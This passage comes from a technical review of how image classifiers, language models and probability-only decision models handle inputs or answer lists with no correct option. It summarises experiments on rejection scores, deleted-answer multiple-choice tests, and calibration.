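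The hypothesis also predicts that a classifier may reject a known animal, such as a cat, if something hides some of its familiar features. In the test of this prediction, blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. If a photograph shows a cat next to an unfamiliar teapot, the classifier should detect the cat's familiar features and miss the teapot. Finding the objects first and scoring each one separately could help. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, a score that also compares parts of an image with the class names performed best for four of eight image-text models.

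*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap," in which unknown classes very similar to a known one tend to get a confident wrong label. For example, a classifier trained on horses but not donkeys may confidently label a donkey a horse, because donkeys have most of a horse's features.

Training on additional classes should provide more useful features. In an experiment with ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, training on the other 80 as well raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. The evidence is more mixed for the prediction that maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance because it uses only the features relevant to each class. Maximum logit won on CIFAR-10, by 0.88 to 0.60, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found that scores from the Mahalanobis family did best in six of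 eight more recent tests of pretrained classifiers.

The blurring experiments explain why logits fall for unknown objects. They don't rule out that the network's features also contain information about new objects that isn't reflected in the logits.

### The wrong-questions critique

Li and colleagues tested that possibility as part of a broader argument that refining rejection scores can't solve the problem. Scores based on logits measure how unsure a classifier is about which label to choose, and scores based on features measure how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input belongs to none of the known classes.

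In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty can also make known objects look unknown. Some ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so uncertainty about the label is justified. Scores based on logits distinguished these photographs from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

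To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both known and unknown images and tested it on new images from the same groups. The oracle did better than the standard scores, but even with the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, its AUROC on difficult unknowns was more than 0.05 short of a perfect 1. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features.

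Much of the gap between the oracle and the standard scores came from irrelevant features. Limiting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unknown images, and the best directions for one collection gave worse results on others. The features therefore contain information about new objects, but a designer who has only known images can't tell which features matter.

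Adding a none-of-the-above option has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to assign cups and skyscrapers to the extra option. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. They also found that training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure lowered its accuracy on altered images of its known classes by more than ten percentage points.

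Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap in a different set of tests. In 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled unknown inputs had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no method without such labels matched it. But a poor result can come from a faulty test as well as from an unsuitable score. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, worse than guessing, because memos were part of its training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

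An indirect measure can still be useful when inputs from new classes also have unusual features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports tests of distance scores from a large pretrained model on eight single-domain benchmarks. Average FPR95 was only 1.09% for unknown inputs from other domains but 81.21% for new classes from the same domain. The critique therefore matters most for unknown inputs that share a domain with the known classes.

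### Evidence for the winning class

Chen and colleagues focus on unknown images that a classifier labels with high confidence, since systems often act on these without human review. Their measure, HC-FKAR, is the share of these images that the system accepts, where high confidence means at least 0.9. If 40 unknown images reach that confidence and the system accepts 30 of them, HC-FKAR is 75%. They also report known accuracy, another name for the correct classification rate.

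On the aircraft images of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, replacing ResNet-50 features with DINOv2 features raised known accuracy from 10.1% to 49.5% with softmax confidence as the score, but it also raised HC-FKAR from 48.4% to 86.9%. With the energy score, known accuracy rose from 20.4% to 66.7% and HC-FKAR from 92.8% to 98.2%.

Their alternative, EGUR-A, takes the classifier's top class and then checks whether the evidence for that class is strong enough to accept the image. The four checks use distances between features.

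| Check | What it measures | When a donkey labelled "horse" would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Distance to the class's nearest training images | It is too far from the training horses |
| Uniqueness | That distance compared with the distance to the closest competing class | It is about as close to the dogs |
| Local consistency | Share of the nearest training images that belong to the class | Its neighbours are a mixture of horses and dogs |
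| Prototype advantage | How much closer the image is to the class's average than to any other class's average | It is almost equally far from two averages |

Each check gives a score *s*ⱼ from 0 to 1, and only the lowest one counts, so strong evidence on one check can't make up for failing another. EGUR-A combines this with a residual risk, *r*_res, based on a residual like ViM's:

$$r = \alpha\,(1-\min_j s_j) + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{res}}$$

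Suppose the donkey scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with a residual risk of 0.4 and α set to 0.6. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the system rejects the donkey if its threshold is below 0.70.

Three of the four checks still compare classes with one another. Only support and the residual measure how well the image fits a class without comparing that class to a competitor. Support seems to be essential. In the aircraft test, removing it from a version without the residual raised HC-FKAR from 24.1% to 61.9%, although that version also rejected slightly fewer known images.

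For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues set each method's threshold so that every method rejected the same share of known images. All methods used DINOv2 features. The last four columns show HC-FKAR, for which lower is better.

| Test | Known images rejected | Softmax confidence | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
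| ImageNet, similar unknowns | 23.8% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A had the lowest HC-FKAR in all three tests, but in the aircraft test it rejected about 70% of known images and correctly labelled only 27%. On aircraft and ImageNet, its HC-FKAR was only slightly lower than ViM's, and it accepted slightly more unknown images overall. On birds, plain softmax confidence accepted fewer unknown images overall than EGUR-A, 9.7% against 11.6%, with almost the same accuracy on known images.

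The four checks contributed little on ImageNet, where the residual alone had an HC-FKAR of 32.3%, slightly better than the full method. EGUR-A gave the checks a weight of 0.2 there, compared with 0.8 for birds. It sets this weight using known images alone, but the rule includes a fixed correction that Chen and colleagues justify by results on unknown images. On a separate collection of cars, the rule chose the best of the five weights, which gave an HC-FKAR of 38.0% and rejected 32.0% of known images.

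EGUR-A can't help when the features of known and unknown images overlap completely, as they nearly did for the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Better classifiers and confident mistakes

The comparison between ResNet-50 and DINOv2 seems to contradict the finding that better classifiers reject better. One reason is that AUROC covers all unknown images and all thresholds, while HC-FKAR covers only confidently labelled unknowns at one threshold. Suppose an old classifier gives high confidence to 100 unknown aircraft and accepts 48 of them, while a new one gives high confidence to 50 and accepts 43. The new classifier makes fewer confident mistakes, but its HC-FKAR is 86%, compared with 48% for the old one.

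The thresholds were different too. At the stricter threshold used in the table, softmax confidence with DINOv2 had a known accuracy of 29.5% and an HC-FKAR of 32.6%, both better than ResNet-50's 10.1% and 48.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks give high confidence to different unknown images, but it suggests that much of the rise to 86.9% came from the choice of threshold.

Strong general features also don't guarantee a good aircraft classifier. Chen and colleagues left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, and maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.565 on the aircraft benchmark. Vaze and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 on the known aircraft and reached 0.823, even on the harder unknowns. The published figures imply that the ResNet-50, which was better at rejecting unknown aircraft, was also more accurate on known aircraft, at 87% or more compared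 with at most 78% for DINOv2.

Better networks still accept many unknown images. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, softmax confidence had an FPR95 on difficult unknowns of 77% with ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2.

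## Tests that remove the correct answer from a list of options

An image classifier can't examine its fixed list of classes, but a language model reads its options in the prompt and can answer in words. It could therefore work out that every option is wrong and write that in its reply. To measure how often models do this, researchers take exam questions that the models can usually answer and delete the correct answer from the options.

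### How the tests work

Researchers have two main ways of getting a language model to answer a multiple-choice question. One is to compare the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and so on as the next token. A softmax over these logits gives each option a probability, as in a classifier with one class per letter. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the letters for "3", "5", "6" and "4" have logits of 1, 2, 0 and 6. The model chooses "4" with a probability of 0.97. Deleting "4" raises the probability of "5" from 0.02 to 0.67 if the other logits stay the same. They may change, however, because the model reads the shorter list before it scores the options.

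The other way is to let the model write out its reasoning and end with a line such as "Answer: B". A program then extracts the letter. If the model calculates 4, its reasoning can then include the fact that 4 isn't on the list.

Some tests replace the deleted answer with "none of the above". Others include an instruction that the model may reject the whole list, and a few give no hint that this is allowed.

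Deleting the labelled answer can still leave a correct option on the list. Kim and Jung (2026) give the example of a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. The labelled ratio is 1:4, but 15:60 is also on the list and is equally correct. They checked 1,237 mathematics questions and excluded 119 that had a wrong label or another defensible answer. Excluding them lowered the share of questions on which GPT-5 picked a listed option from 17.5% to 11.6%, so roughly 40% of its apparent errors came from the excluded questions.

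Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, also left out unsuitable questions. One such question asked for the name of an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. Without "a fetus" on the list, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide which questions were suitable, but it agreed with people on only 72% of a sample of 200 questions. Some unsuitable questions probably remained, which would make the models look worse than they were.

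### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The table shows their accuracy with the original options and with one option replaced by "none of the above".

| Model | Original options | Replaces a wrong option | Replaces the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
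| Average of 28 models | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.350 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.934 | 0.862 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.908 | 0.852 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.892 | 0.828 | 0.487 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.802 | 0.760 | 0.206 |

Average accuracy fell by more than half when "none of the above" was correct. Claude 3 Haiku scored below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the option. Accuracy also fell slightly when the option replaced a wrong answer, which suggests that models sometimes chose it even though the correct answer was on the list.

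People find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which students' average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The models' scores fell further, but on different questions. Tam and colleagues also compare the models to eyewitnesses, who tend to pick somebody from a line-up even when they should pick nobody.

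The effect depended strongly on the subject. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. (The paper's abstract gives smaller drops, of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics.) Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then look for it among the options. In business ethics it has to compare the options with one another, and the best one can seem right even when all of them are wrong.

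### The least incorrect option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, propose that models often answer multiple-choice questions (MCQA) by comparing the options. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then asked the model whether each option was true or false on its own. On MMLU, GPT-4o labelled 95% of the correct options true and 73% of the wrong ones false. Llama 3 70B labelled 97% of the correct options true but only 42% of the wrong ones false, so it labelled most of the wrong options true even though it had never chosen them from the list.

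Asking about one option at a time is similar to giving each class its own sigmoid score, since the options no longer compete. The results fit the proposal, but they could also come from a tendency to answer "yes". In another test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33%. A bias towards "yes" can't explain these failures, because the models had already picked out the correct answer to every question.

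In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with models that answer questions about videos. The table shows results on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long videos. The last three columns give the share of questions on which a model detected that the correct answer was missing.

| Model | Accuracy with original options | "None of the above" added | Instructions allow rejecting the list | No hint |
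|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 61% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 31% | 28% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75% | 21% | 23% | 2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 79% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

InternVL3 had the highest accuracy but was the worst at detecting a missing answer. Without a hint, every model almost always picked one of the wrong options.

Low confidence was a poor sign that the correct answer was missing. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared the probability that six models gave their chosen letter before and after the correct answer was replaced with "none of the above". The two distributions overlapped heavily. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 had a confidence near 1 on the vast majority of questions in both cases. The probability of "none of the above" was usually close to zero. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, Tam and colleagues found that confidence fell by an average of only 0.03. A system that declined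 to answer whenever confidence was low would therefore miss most of these errors.

Wang, Lin and colleagues found that the odds of a model choosing "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had originally answered correctly. Being able to answer a question helped models detect that the correct answer was missing, but most models still usually failed to detect this.

Models were less likely to notice that the right answer was missing when the wrong options were similar to it, as with near unknowns in image tests. In questions about the order or timing of events, the wrong options were closer in meaning to the deleted answer. Qwen3-VL recognised a missing answer on 17% of all questions in a second video test, but on only 2% of those that required reasoning about time. When models were shown more frames of each video, they answered the original questions more accurately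 but recognised missing answers less often. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail helps a model match one of the options to the video without making it check more carefully whether any option is correct.

### Counting false "none" answers

A model that always answered "none of the above" would get a perfect score on questions with no other correct option. The video study offered that answer only when it was right, so a high score can't show whether a model recognized that the other options were wrong or just tended to reject the options it was given.

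Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of answer in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*. They asked eight models to identify crop diseases, pests, plant species and the quality of produce in photographs. Each question listed up to four classes, followed by "none of the above" and "I don't know", and the correct class was missing from 30% of the questions. In one version, the wrong options were plausible, such as other diseases of the same crop. In the other version, the wrong options came from different collections of photographs and were often easy to rule out. The table shows how often four of the models answered "none of the above".

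| Model | Plausible options, correct class missing | Plausible options, correct class listed | Implausible options, correct class missing | Implausible options, correct class listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.5% | 15.4% | 62.3% | 28.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 62.4% | 29.5% | 76.0% | 42.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.2% | 32.5% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.7 | 49.6% | 25.3% | 41.3% | 25.7% |

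When the options were implausible, Ministral recognised a missing answer two thirds of the time, more often than Gemma. But it also rejected the list on half of the questions that had a correct option. In 1,000 questions with implausible options, about 200 of its "none" answers would be right and 346 wrong, so only 37% of its rejections would be justified, compared with about 49% for Gemma.

Implausible options made seven of the eight models answer "none" more often, whether or not the correct class was on the list. The gap between the "none" rates with and without the correct class grew for six models, but by less than eight percentage points. A test with carelessly chosen wrong options can therefore make a model look much better at detecting missing answers than it would be in a field, where the alternatives are usually similar diseases of the same crop.

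A single accuracy figure hides this behaviour because it depends on how many answers the designers remove. If *r* is the share of questions with no correct class listed,

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times A_{\text{missing}} + (1-r) \times A_{\text{listed}}$$

where the two *A* terms are the model's accuracy on each kind of question. With implausible options, Ministral scored 66.5% on questions with a missing answer and 29.8% on the others. Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.5 increased its overall accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced it by 7.2, while its behaviour hardly changed. Muse Glimmer would rank first among the models at 0.5 and fourth at 0.1.

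Training can produce the same trade-off. Tam and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of right and wrong responses, including questions with "none of the above" as the correct answer. On MMLU, its accuracy doubled from 0.285 to 0.577 when that option was correct, but fell from 0.641 to 0.547 when it was wrong. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions that the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 0.182 to 0.389 in the first case and fell from 0.390 to 0.300 in the second. The gains were larger than the losses, so the model had probably learned more than a general tendency to choose "none of the above". At the MMLU figures, the training improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the questions have no correct option.

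### Newer models, instructions and penalties

More recent models do better. *MetaMedQA* is a set of 1,373 medical questions, including some with no correct option and others that can't be answered. Griot and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and argued that language models lack the awareness of their own knowledge that medical reasoning requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results on the same questions for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model.

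| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.582 | 0.819 |

GPT-5.5 was much better on every measure, so the failure isn't inherent to language models. It still failed to recognise about a third of the cases where the correct answer was missing, and its average confidence remained high when it was wrong. According to the preprint, good calibration and recognising a missing answer are partly separate skills.

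Kim and Jung tested whether a penalty for wrong answers makes models more careful. They took ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and deleted the correct option. The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN", and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. To distinguish not knowing the answer from failing to reject the list, they looked at the questions each model had answered correctly three times out of three when the correct option was present. On these, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 9.1% and GPT-4.1 nano 45.5%.

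The wording of the instruction mattered far more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve. Telling it to abstain if unsure did not lower the rate (32.5%), perhaps because its confidence in the answer it had calculated was high. Telling it to abstain if no choice was correct cut the rate to 9.1%. Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points had almost no effect on any model.

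These penalties were all mild, so the results don't show that models ignore penalties in general. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, guessing is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 0.2, and a penalty of 2 raises that threshold only to one third. A model that suspected a misprint in the question could reasonably guess. However, Kim and Jung also cite RiskEval, another test, in which models often failed to abstain even when high penalties made abstaining the better choice.

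Two of GPT-5 mini's responses show how a model can solve a problem and still choose a wrong option. In one, it correctly calculated a sum of about 1.582, found no such option and picked 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it found that the answer was 3 and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then concluded that the question must have been meant as a related problem with the answer 6, and chose 6. Ordinary exam scoring, which never rewards an abstention, may encourage models to choose an option even when they have found that the correct answer is missing.

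Models usually do better on these tests when they write out their reasoning. When Kim and Jung asked for an immediate answer, the rate of wrong choices on questions that the model could solve rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The rate hardly changed for GPT-5 mini, which reasons internally before it replies. In the video study, Qwen3-VL recognised missing answers 17% of the time, and 48% of the time when instructed to check each option step by step. With those instructions, its replies grew from about 8 to 1,057 tokens (short pieces of text), and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by three percentage points.

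Reasoning helps less when there is nothing to calculate. On a smaller set of questions from several subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it could solve, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options. Like the video study, their experiment can't show how often a cautious model would abstain unnecessarily, because it offered abstention only after deleting the correct answer.

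### Why an extra option is only a partial repair

A softmax over letters treats "none of the above" as one more option, chosen only if its logit is the highest, although it should mean that each of the other options has failed some standard. In the "2 + 2" example without the correct answer, the logits were 1, 2 and 0. If "none of the above" is added with a logit of 1.5, it gets a probability of 0.29, and "5" is chosen with 0.47. If "5" is replaced with an absurd option whose logit is 0, "none of the above" is chosen with 0.49. All the listed answers are wrong in both cases, but the outcome depends on how high the highest of their logits is.

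The same competition can explain the false "none" answers in the agricultural study. If an unsure model gives the correct disease a logit of 1.4 and "none of the above" a logit of 1.5, it picks "none of the above." If a plausible wrong disease had a logit of 2, the model would pick that instead. Written reasoning can avoid this competition if the model first works out its own answer and then checks the options against it. But the model can also go back to comparing the options with each other, as GPT-5 mini did when it looked for the closest number.

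Small changes in the wording of a "none of the above" option affect how often models choose it. Tam and colleagues tried four phrasings on questions with no correct answer. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.323 with "None of the above" but only 0.134 with "Answer not found". GPT-4o mini's scores ranged from 0.376 to 0.494. A threshold or penalty chosen for one phrasing may therefore not suit another, even though they mean much the same thing.

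The order of the options also affects the results. When Wang, Lin and colleagues moved "none of the above" through the four positions in the list, Qwen3-VL chose it 18% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came third. Ranario and colleagues found that putting "none of the above" and "I don't know" in random places instead of at the end lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points for five of seven models when the options were plausible. Individual answers were much less stable than these averages. Across five random orders of the same plausible options, the models gave the same answer every time on only 27% to 57% of the questions.

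Adding an "I don't know" option doesn't solve the problem either. In the agricultural study, models rarely chose it, and did so about as often when the correct class was listed as when it was missing. When Ranario and colleagues removed the option, Gemma 4 31B correctly answered "none" 4.9 percentage points more often when the correct class was missing, but also wrongly answered "none" 5.6 points more often when it was listed. The model had apparently been choosing "I don't know" in some uncertain cases where it would otherwise have answered "none".

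### From exam questions to actions

Exam questions normally include a correct answer, so a student who calculates 1.582 and finds that the closest option is 1.618 might choose it too, suspecting a rounding error. The tests therefore measure both a model's ability to recognise that the answer is missing and its tendency to treat the mismatch as the examiner's mistake. The same convention would not justify an animal feeder choosing the closest available food for a donkey, because nobody had promised that the right food was in stock.

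Most of the better results also depend on telling the model that the list may be incomplete. People who write a menu of actions for a software system may not think to include this warning, because they expect the menu to cover every case. The test closest to that situation is the video condition without a hint, where no model recognised that the correct answer was missing in more than 5% of cases, even with step-by-step reasoning.

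The penalties in the prompts are only numbers, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A model might be more careful when an action would delete a file or give a patient a drug, or less careful because the task seems urgent, and exam scores can't show which. The task in these tests also ends when the model answers "none of the above". A system that finds no suitable action still has to decide whether to look for another tool, ask somebody or stop, possibly partway through a job, when stopping has drawbacks too.

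## Measurements of models that return only probabilities over supplied options

A language model can write that none of the options in an exam question is correct, but a decision model can't, because it produces no text. A program sends the model a description of a situation, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev on 15 September 2026, and Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions work in a similar way. Programmers can use these models to sort messages, check documents or pick an agent's next action. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a conference talk, describes a customer-support system in which Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund and ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible.

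### How decision models answer

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of question. A Choice offers up to 255 options and returns probabilities that sum to 1. A Noul asks a yes/no question and returns the probability of "yes". A Score places the input on a scale with 2 to 10 levels. One request can contain many questions, and Jev answers each independently.

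A Choice therefore has the same limit as a softmax classifier, except that the user writes a new list of classes for each request. Separate Nouls work like sigmoid scores and can all be low.

Jev also returns a separate confidence value, which depends on the highest probability and the number of options *K*:

$$\text{confidence value} = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

The adjusted value is 0 for an even split and 1 when a single option gets everything. A highest probability of 0.5 gives a value of 0 with two options but 0.44 with ten. The adjustment makes lists of different lengths easier to compare, but it can't show whether any option fits, because it uses only the Choice probabilities. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, found that ranking Jev's answers by the adjusted value gave almost the same order as ranking them by the highest probability.

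The models' makers encourage users to rely on the probabilities. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, quotes TypeSafe's statement that "Higher probability should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct" and Liquid AI's description of "calibrated probabilities across a fixed set of outcomes". OpenAI recommends setting probability thresholds for routing, filtering and review. An example in TypeSafe's documentation uses a threshold of 0.25 to select the two correct options out of three.

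Outsiders don't know how Jev produces its probabilities. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that TypeSafe describes a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built two similar open models from ordinary language models. These take the logits for the answer's first token, keep only those of the option labels and apply a softmax.

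The research is also very new. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Every study of TypeSafe's hosted model that named a version used 1.13. Liquid AI and OpenAI publish no version numbers, so a later test may use a different version of the model.

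### Lists with no correct option

Munot tested all three models in October 2026 on three collections. MetaTool pairs users' requests with software tools, and HotpotQA pairs questions with passages. ECtHR pairs the facts of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with articles of the European Convention that a state may have violated. Most lists had ten options.

Munot made lists with no correct option either by drawing options at random from elsewhere in the collection or by keeping only the wrong options that came with the request, question or case. The original wrong options tend to be harder to rule out. The table shows the average confidence on these lists and how often each model chose "none of the above" when Munot added that option.

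| Options on the list | Confidence: Jev | Confidence: d1 | Confidence: Luna | Chose "none": Jev | Chose "none": d1 | Chose "none": Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Tools, original | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Passages, random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages, original | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
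| Legal articles, original | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The models gave their top option an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87, although every option was wrong. An even split over the ten options would have given each one 0.1.

Adding "none of the above" nearly solved the problem for random options. Liquid d1 chose it on 98% of the random tool lists, but without it the model gave a wrong tool an average probability of 0.74. The model could evidently detect that the tools didn't fit, but probabilities over the original list couldn't show this.

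The legal lists were much harder. They came from 153 cases in which the state had violated none of the ten articles, according to the collection's labels. The facts of these cases still describe a complaint, so a model may have recognised which article the complaint concerned but misjudged whether the state had violated it. The low figures may therefore reflect poor legal judgement as well as a tendency to pick an option when none fits.

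Like the video study, this test offered "none of the above" only when it was correct, so the percentages don't measure false rejections. Deußer and colleagues measured both kinds of error on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 known purposes and an out-of-scope option. Jev caught 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of the requests it put in that category belonged there. These results and the published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 1% of the requests that had a correct option.

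Luna can refuse a request, returning no probabilities and giving no reason. It refused 46% of the lists of random options, some of which included "none of the above", and about 4% of the remaining lists, excluding a separate test with identical options. Munot changed one refused request in several ways. Luna answered after Munot added either a fitting passage or "none of the above" to the list. Refusal may therefore be a useful sign that nothing fits, although the evidence about what causes it comes from a single request. Jev and d1 did not refuse any requests.

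### Probability as a share of the total

An option's probability can change greatly when another option is removed, even though it fits the request as well as before. For lists with several correct options, Munot removed the correct one with the highest probability and sent the rest again. On the tool lists, the average probability of the next correct tool rose from 0.11 to 0.71 for Jev, from 0.16 to 0.62 for d1, and from 0.11 to 0.53 for Luna.

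In another experiment, each list contained five identical copies of one correct option, with random names to tell them apart. A measure of fit should be high for all five. But probabilities that sum to 1 can give all five at most 0.2 each, which looks like strong doubt about a correct option. At that score, a threshold of 0.25 would reject every copy.

The models didn't split the probability evenly among the copies. For a question about a role played by Shirley Temple, Luna gave the first copy of the correct passage 0.82 and the other four between 0.02 and 0.09. Liquid d1 gave the first copy 0.66 and Jev gave it 0.43. Depending on the collection, the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to the copies was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for Luna. Both d1 and Luna picked the first copy in at least 76% of their answers.

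Position mattered less when only one tool was correct. Moving that tool from first to tenth place raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for Jev and 4 for d1, and lowered it by 13 for Luna. Models can apparently pick a clearly better option even when it is in a poor position, but position can determine most of the split when several options fit equally well.

### Calibration with and without a correct option

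Some studies report that Jev is well calibrated, which may seem to contradict these results. Deußer and colleagues tested it on 37 datasets, 22 of which supplied Choice questions for their calibration analysis. Across 279,925 answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.8 percentage points. Confidence was also useful for deciding which answers to accept. On a collection of banking requests, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the most confident half of its answers. Duan and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.3 points on their own benchmark, smaller than for any text-generating model they tested.

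Both findings hold because nearly all of these questions have a correct option, and calibration on such questions doesn't extend to lists without one. Munot's legal cases include both kinds of list. On the 655 cases with exactly one violated article, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for Jev and 1 for each of the other models. On the 153 cases with no violation, every listed article was wrong, yet average confidence was 0.83 or more.

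### Medical questions with two ways to reject

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave Jev the medical questions from MetaMedQA, some of which have no correct medical answer. Every list of options included "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "I don't know" is the correct choice for some questions, including those about a fictional organ. The researchers also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Sol, with and without reasoning, for comparison.

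| Questions | Response | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" is correct (115) | Chose it | 53.9% | 73.9% | 69.6% |
| "I don't know" is correct (162) | Chose it | 10.5% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| About a fictional organ (100) | Medical answer | 52 | 63 | 40 |
| About a fictional organ (100) | "None of the above" | 38 | 28 | 56 |
| About a fictional organ (100) | "I don't know" | 10 | 9 | 4 |

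"None of the above" counts as an error on the fictional-organ questions, but it is a reasonable way to reject a list of medical answers about an organ that doesn't exist. If it counts as a rejection along with the correct answer, Jev rejected 48 of the 100 lists. GPT-6 Sol rejected 37 with reasoning and 60 without, so reasoning didn't help it here.

Jev chose "I don't know" only 18 times, and was correct in 17 of them. It rejected only 3% of the questions that had a correct medical answer. The prompt didn't warn either model that some questions were unanswerable. In earlier research on the same questions, such warnings raised the share of "I don't know" questions that GPT-4o recognised from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't try a warning with Jev.

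Jev gave a medical answer to 157 of the 277 questions that had no correct one. Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have avoided at least 109 (69%) of these mistakes, because only 48 of all its errors reached that level. But the user would also have had to hand over 47% of all the questions. Confidence may work better here than on Munot's lists because the two rejection options take some probability from the medical answers.

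### A possible third answer

In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) argues that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer that a Choice leaves out. The evidence comes from Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 true-or-false items with known probabilities. One item describes 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, then states that an object drawn at random is a zor, which has a probability of 0.8.

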